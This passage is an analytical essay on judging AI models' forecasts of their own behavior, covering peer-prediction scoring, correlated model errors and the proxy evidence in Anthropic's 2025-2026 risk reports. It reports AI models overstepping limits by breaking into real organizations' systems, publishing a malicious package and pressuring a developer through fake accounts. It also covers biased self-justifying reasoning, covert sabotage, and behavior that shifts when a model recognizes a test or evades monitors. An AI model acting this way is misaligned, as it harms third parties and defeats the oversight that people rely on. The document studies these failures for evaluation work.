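where a and b are the weights of the two aims. The best forecast f is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects θ and m to be. If everyone has independent, unbiased information, a forecaster's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about m, so they report it. A larger reward for agreement then gives them a reason to gather better information.

Forecasters would earn the same reward for agreeing on an answer that took little effort, so they must also expect others to work hard. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster known to work hard can be enough, if everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. The organizer also has to prevent collusion.

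The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for forecasting close to the outcomes and another group prizes for forecasting close to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than those of a group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which included the forecasters' uncertainty ranges, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

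In the summer of 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the participants' median forecast for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September. At least half the forecasters were too low by more than 200,000, and agreement between the teams could not have revealed this error.

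Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using information that the other team lacks, which is a particular drawback when an AI predicts its own behavior. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that somebody on the other side probably has the same information. But an evaluator asks an AI about itself in the hope of learning something outsiders don't know. If outsiders put the chance of a clean month at 98% and the AI's correct estimate is 70%, an honest answer has a penalty of 0.28², or 0.078, while repeating the outsiders' figure has none.

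The choice of panel also matters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's view. An AI rewarded for matching the specialists would give different forecasts from one rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

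### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which forecasters take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some information of their own and announces a new probability. After each announcement, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last forecast, r, then stands in for the outcome. A forecaster who changed the probability from p to q receives

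r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For example, a forecaster who raises the probability of a clean year from 0.90 to 0.95 gains 0.03 if the final forecast is 0.97, but loses 0.02 if the final forecast is 0.90.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. Otherwise they might exaggerate, because later forecasters learn from what they announce, and agreement on an extreme probability pays more than agreement on a moderate one. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as more forecasters with independent information follow. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue that is right 90% of the time, whatever the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound under which 11 later clues are enough for a forecaster to expect the last forecast to be within one percentage point of their own honest forecast. If each clue is right only 70% of the time, the bound requires 45.

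Under the right conditions, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if the others are honest. The forecasters must be fully rational, start from the same prior and know this about each other. Their private information must also be independent once the outcome is given, so that one forecaster's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Even then, other equilibria exist, such as everyone repeating the same number, which earns no reward, or everyone swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no".

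There is little practical evidence that self-resolving markets work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle it, so their good forecasts are no evidence that a self-resolving market works.

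Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related method, peer prediction, to language models. They reward an answer for helping a third model, the expert, predict another model's answer. If the expert's probability for that model's answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. Training on such rewards restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through malicious finetuning, even when the expert was a far smaller model. Honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that it is still approximately an equilibrium when priors differ, provided that the pool of models is large enough and their priors are drawn independently.

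### When the other forecasters are copies

Copies of one model are convenient forecasters, but they don't provide independent information. Asking many of them averages out the randomness in their answers but leaves any error that comes from their shared weights. Two teams of copies could agree almost perfectly under reciprocal scoring and both be badly wrong. Copies may also be able to collude without communicating.

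If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judged the quality of AI answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The ten were therefore worth only about 3.5 independent judges, even when they all agreed. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had higher correlations, of 0.36 to 0.39. At 0.39, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Exact copies that always make the same errors are worth one.

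Using models from different developers helps, but their errors are still far from independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unknown quantities. Averaging their answers would have reduced their biases by a factor of about 3.9 if the biases had been independent, but on two of the question sets it reduced them by factors of only 1.00 (no reduction) and 1.04. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors. An evaluator who replaces weak forecasters with more accurate ones may therefore make the group's errors less independent.

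The problem may be just as serious for self-predictions, since a model's reports about itself fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own. Human forecasters would add more independent information, unless they all rely on the same audit reports.

### Short-run questions as stand-ins

An evaluator can score an AI's forecasts of what it will do this month and use the results to judge its forecasts for the next ten years. This works only if accuracy over short periods predicts accuracy over long ones. The limited evidence on that is mostly about human forecasters. One reason it is limited, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, is that vague wording makes many old forecasts difficult or impossible to score. An evaluator would have the same trouble scoring an AI's forecast that "I will hold the same values".

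Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of whether various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers calculated how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't. The table shows the chance that an event that happened had been given a higher probability than one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

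| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, by specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, by other experts | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, by both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that depended on the subject. The average squared error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The forecasts that were most accurate at 5 years also lost the least accuracy by 25 years, which somewhat supports using short-run accuracy as a guide to long-run accuracy. But this compares only three sets of forecasts from a few dozen people, and the researchers deliberately chose events that change slowly, whereas developers replace AI models far more often than countries acquire nuclear weapons.

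The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over 5 years becomes 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, over 25 years. When forecasters started from a risk of 10% or more, most of their forecasts for longer periods were below what this formula gives. The nuclear specialists came closest to it and were also the most accurate, so coherence again went with accuracy. An AI that states 98% confidence in its behavior for each month and 95% for the year makes the same kind of mistake.

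Short-run scores are least useful for rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within 25 years an average probability of 11%, while the other experts gave it 18%. No such war occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. For the next 100 years, the two groups' forecasts were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record hardly helps. Similarly, the forecaster who gives an AI's worst possible conduct the lowest probability has the best record until that conduct happens.

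Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose combining ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes are too distant to check. They acknowledge that the gains may be limited to horizons of one to five years.

### Errors that everyone shares

A forecast can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose an AI is about to start working unsupervised. The AI, several other models and a panel of people all base their forecasts on its clean record of supervised work. They put the chance of getting through each month without a violation at 99.6%, given no earlier violations, and the chance of getting through the year without one at 95%. But the AI behaves differently without supervision, and the true chances are 90% and 28%.

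The forecasts are coherent, so no Dutch book can be made against them. The forecasters all agree, so they all get top marks under reciprocal scoring. They also look like good forecasters on short-run questions about supervised tasks, because the condition that changes the AI's behavior never arises in those tasks.

Someone who suspected the truth would have a reason not to say so. In a self-resolving market that stands at 95%, announcing 28% loses about 1.03 if the last forecast is still 95%, while repeating 95% loses nothing. In theory, rational forecasters would treat the 28% as evidence and lower their own forecasts, but if many later forecasters rely on the supervised record, they could push the market back up.

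## The evidence developers use in place of waiting

AI developers release models long before anyone can know how they will behave over millions of tasks. In the meantime, they rely on proxy evidence, meaning evidence available now that stands in for the outcome. Anthropic explains its reasoning from such evidence in unusual detail. It published a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. It followed this with the first edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) in February 2026, an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a single model in April, and a second edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Each report assesses roughly the claim that the company's models will not, on their own initiative, do something that contributes to a catastrophe.

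| Report | Most capable models covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | models in use in summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | low |

These ratings are not probabilities, so nobody can score them later as they could score a forecast of 2%. Anthropic also changed its definition of the risk, which included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work in February but excluded honest mistakes in April.

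### The 2026 incidents

Claude models broke into real organizations' systems four times during cybersecurity tests, so some of this evidence can be checked against an outcome. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, one outside partner built all the tests. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model's task was to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

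Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its targets were real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued.

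In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they did.

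The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

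Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They used most of the kinds of evidence in the table below. Each kind supports a claim about future behavior only if a further assumption holds.

| Evidence | Inference | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and replayed tasks | The model behaved well in tests, so it will behave well in use | It treats tests like real tasks, and the tests include the conditions that matter |
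| Rates in samples | Very rare misconduct follows the same pattern as less rare misconduct | Future tasks come from the same mix as the samples |
| Training history and earlier models | Similar training has produced well-behaved models before | The new model resembles the old ones in the relevant ways |
| Internal activity | Researchers found no sign of a hidden aim | They would recognize one, and it was active in the cases they studied |
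| Limits on capability | The model couldn't do serious harm or hide a plan to | The tests find the real limit, and it lasts as long as the claim |
| Deployment records | Nobody has seen serious misconduct in use | Somebody would have noticed it, and future use will be similar |

### Simulated and replayed tasks

In February, Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its assessments was that a model might recognize tests and behave differently in them. It tried to make the tests more realistic by using the instructions and tools its own staff use, basing scenarios on descriptions of real high-stakes work, and filtering out unrealistic messages. It also ran most of its important tests in two versions, an ordinary one and one in which researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to recognize the test. If a model falsified 1% of records in the ordinary version and 6%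 in the altered one, the ordinary result would be a poor guide to its behavior in real work.

Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, and this moderately affected its behavior, mainly how readily it went along with harmful requests. Anthropic judged the problem manageable at the model's level of capability, partly because it also had data from real use.

A test can also miss problems if it starts every task from the beginning. The UK institute gave Mythos Preview some tasks from the beginning and others in which the earlier steps already leaned toward sabotage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model didn't start sabotage in the fresh tasks. In the continued tasks, it carried on with the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and mostly covertly. Claims about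 long stretches of work need tests with continued tasks, because only the first task in a series of 100 has no earlier work behind it, and an early lapse becomes part of the situation the model faces later.

Bad results in a simulation are easier to interpret than good ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. These cases refute any claim that the models never do such things under those conditions, though they don't show how often the conditions will arise. If the models had behaved well in the same simulations, that would have been evidence only about the scenarios the researchers had thought of.

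Training on prompts that resemble a test can also make the test's results misleading. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that training on prompts close to an evaluation lowered the measured misconduct but did not improve results on held-out tests, which were unlike the training prompts. An evaluator who saw only the first result would conclude that the model had become safer. If a developer trains a model on a hundred stories in which an AI refuses to falsify a safety log, then tests it on a new story of the same kind, the model may score well because it has learned to be honest, or only because it has learned how such stories should end.

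To reduce this risk, Anthropic generated many test scenarios anew for each run, and in February it said it had used none of its specific test scenarios in training. It had trained Opus 4.6 on separate examples about sycophancy, but not on the most serious kinds of sabotage it tested for. Even so, Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation not designed to test alignment, revealed mildly concerning behavior that Anthropic had not expected from its main assessment. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, that the report includes a review by Claude itself. In that review, Claude raised the concern that a developer who knows what it will measure may train toward the measurement, and Mowshowitz shares this concern.

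### Extrapolating from samples to rare behavior

If a model shows no violations on 1,000 test prompts, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and co-authors, 2025) extracts more information from the same prompts by estimating how close each one came to producing the bad behavior.

For each prompt, let p be the probability that the model's reply shows the behavior. A model assigns a probability to every word it might write, so researchers can calculate p for a specific harmful text even if the model never produces it. For other behaviors, they sample many replies to the same prompt. They then convert each p into a score,

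s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above s falls roughly in a straight line as s increases. The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in the sample and extend it to the point where the share is 1/n. That gives the score they expect from the worst of n prompts. A straight line here means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

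Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in a million. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | p for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 20.7 | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
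| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

One reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would have at most a 0.1% chance of revealing the behavior. But the forecast is that, among a million prompts from users, the prompt most likely to produce the behavior would do so about once in 60 attempts. Jones and co-authors found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

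The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The incidents show why this assumption matters. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one transcript in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. But when Anthropic built a similar exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Because the condition that made misconduct common was rare, extending a line fitted to ordinary exercises would not have predicted the misconduct unless some of those exercises came close to that condition.

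Extrapolation is also less trustworthy if a model chooses when to misbehave, because its rare failures may not follow the pattern of its common ones. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6's ability to do this but had no confidence in the result, because the testing had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability.

### Training history and earlier models

Before testing a new model, Anthropic expects it to be reasonably safe. In February it gave three reasons for expecting this of Opus 4.6. People had used earlier models widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of a consistent hidden aim. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability. And when researchers tried to create misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment.

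Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 the details of the training environments and asked it to score each one from 0 (no concern) to 100. None of the environments it managed to grade scored above 18, and some that involved solving math problems scored highest. These scores are only as reliable as the model's judgment, but few people could read every training environment themselves.

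Anthropic warned in February that it could not use this argument for all future models, because it depends on each model closely resembling the last. By April the argument was weaker. The gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For example, it had checked its training environments before training began and fixed many problems, but missed others.

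Earlier models' behavior gave some indication of what Mythos 5 would do. Mythos Preview had taken reckless actions, such as searching for users' credentials. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then rationalized taking part in it. The incidents with Mythos 5 were similar in kind but much more severe, and Anthropic had not anticipated that severity.

Training records didn't fully explain the incidents afterward either. Anthropic searched its training data back to the Claude 4 models and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. The training runs contained examples of it, but they did not become more common as training went on. The behavior had declined overall from one released model to the next, but Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on tests of the behaviors seen in the incidents. An evaluator who extended the trend would have been too optimistic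 about that model.

### Measurements inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity could in principle reveal aims that never appear in its behavior. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal computations represent, spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought the researchers would probably have found a misaligned aim that was active in many kinds of situations, but did not think they were likely to find one that was inactive in the situations they studied. For example, if an AI would divert money only when handling a very large payment, researchers who watch it process small payments may find no sign of that aim.

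Developers can test such methods by creating a model with a known fault and asking investigators to find it. In Anthropic's first major exercise, human investigators identified the fault in a small model that researchers had trained to hide it. In a second, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 faults without human help. Later exercises caught all four models that had become misaligned through training and all three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. These exercises tested Anthropic's auditing methods in general, not just its internal measurements. Most of the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the first exercise was the only one in which researchers had worked extensively to make the fault hard to find.

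Developers may also be able to check what a model says about itself by measuring its internal states. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had repeatedly asked researchers to verify its self-reports this way. Researchers did so for the PyPI incident, and the measurements weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated. This fits Anthropic's revised account, but most of the support for that account came from changing the evidence shown to the model and observing its behavior. The model's answers to later questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

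### Limits on capability

A developer may not need to know a model's goals if the model cannot do serious harm. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its assigned work, and the model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. It also made ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. Anthropic argued that such an unreliable model could hardly keep an aim hidden across many monitored interactions.

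Capability tests stop being useful when models become too good at them. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's rating. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the trend from earlier models.

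A limit measured today may not last as long as the model. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a program run faster. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with new supporting software, more than twice what the same weights achieved with the standard setup. A claim that rests on what a model can't do may therefore fail when somebody gives the model better tools, even if its dispositions don't change.

### Deployment records

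Evidence from real use doesn't depend on a test being realistic, but a clean record is informative only if someone would have noticed a violation. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, staff preparing material for METR found those transcripts and, with them, a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

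The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know about it when it published its February report on that model, so the evidence behind the report's main conclusion lacked an event that readers would have wanted to know about. The incident doesn't refute that conclusion, because Anthropic still sees no evidence of a hidden aim. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the August report, which relies on Anthropic's ability to notice serious misconduct. Anthropic had noticed none of the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts.

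Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the first three incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, but the ones that review a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. An absence of alarms is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior when it comes from the second kind of monitor.

After a failure, developers can test whether newer models have improved. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute also disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the institute's scenario because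 of improved training or because they noticed the test.

### "We looked and found nothing"

Anthropic's February argument combines the evidence in three steps:

1. Its normal training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with a dangerous aim that it pursues consistently.
2. An extensive assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such an aim.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such an aim from that assessment.

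Anthropic concludes that the model is very unlikely to have such an aim. It adds that even if the model did, limits on its ability to plan in secret, together with security and monitoring, would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

Bayes' rule shows why the third step matters so much. Let m be the probability of a dangerous aim before the assessment, and d the chance that the assessment would find one if it existed. If a safe model always passes, the probability after a clean result is

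m(1 − d) / (1 − md).

Suppose m, the probability before an audit that a model has a hidden aim, is 5%, and d is the probability that the audit would detect such an aim. If d is 95%, a clean result reduces the probability of a hidden aim to 0.26%. If d is 70%, the share of faults that the automated auditor found, the probability falls only to 1.6%. If the model can hide its aim completely, d is 0 and the probability stays at 5%.

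Adding more tests doesn't help much if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and a 10% chance that a model with such an aim could hide it from every test. Otherwise, each test would independently catch it 95% of the time. If the model passes one test, the probability that it has a dangerous aim falls from 5% to about 0.76%. Passing ten tests lowers it only to 0.52%, and to go below that, an evaluator would need better evidence that the model can't hide its aims, not more tests.

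The August argument is more elaborate but depends on a similar assumption. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the argument's structure. Anthropic divides misalignment into known forms, unknown forms that affect many situations (pervasive), and unknown forms that affect only some (context-dependent). For each, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

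| Form of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, because Anthropic has seen examples | low | low |
| Unknown, pervasive | very low | no separate estimate | somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | no separate estimate | low, after allowing for the chance that it exists | low |

Anthropic supports these entries with five of its eight claims. Two more are that it has considered the important routes to catastrophe and that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low. The remaining one, Claim 1, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. According to the forum post, many of the other claims treat the absence of evidence as evidence of safety, which works only if Claim 1 is true. Anthropic acknowledges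 that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but objects to other steps in the argument. He sees little reason to expect safeguards to limit the harm from a pervasive fault that nobody had found, since such a fault would mean Anthropic had badly misunderstood its models. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. No amount of supervised conduct can rule out this late-change hypothesis. Anthropic is also less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment, and lists among its report's limitations that some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

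### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating in August. In Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's report, the claims taken at face value would still have implied a very low risk from naturally arising misalignment, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. These explanations are consistent, because the incidents showed that Anthropic's tests could miss serious misconduct, even though they didn't reveal a model planning to cause a catastrophe. That lowers d in the calculation above.

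Mowshowitz also notes that the argument could not have supported a lower rating, because Anthropic puts the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

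The reason for the agreement matters for any claim about the future. If a model is safe because of its values, a more capable successor with the same values might be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, developers need a new argument for a more capable one. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

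Outside reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call theirs relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR later had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Readers of that assessment therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment.

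### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

The closest equivalents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the system cards and safety reports that accompany their models. These documents apply OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks focus mainly on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them, so they depend heavily on capability tests.

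Published analysis of what models might do of their own accord is more limited. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no substantive analysis of loss of control in the system card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was the only company document it found that explicitly discussed, for a particular release, the danger that misalignment might spread among copies of a model while they are in use.

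METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the pilot exercise. A shared assessment makes the companies easier to compare, but this one covered a single month.

### Measured tasks and the length of the claims

METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a length of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

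Many self-predictions reach much further. If each task would take a skilled person 27 hours, "I will falsify no record in the next 100 tasks" covers 2,700 hours of work, or well over a year of full-time employment. If the trend continued, models would be able to complete single tasks of that length in about two years. An evaluator can already give a model 100 separate tasks, but the whole series is only one trial of whether the model can complete all 100 without a violation. Thirty series without a violation would amount to 81,000 hours of skilled work, and by the rule of three, the chance of a violation in the next series could still be as high as 10%.

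METR's figure measures what models can do but does not directly measure how they behave while doing it. In the 2026 incidents, models kept working for 10 to 34 hours, and much of the harm came from the way they kept looking for a way to finish the task. As models become able to work longer, developers can run longer tests, but customers can also assign longer tasks, so the tests may remain shorter than the work they are meant to predict.
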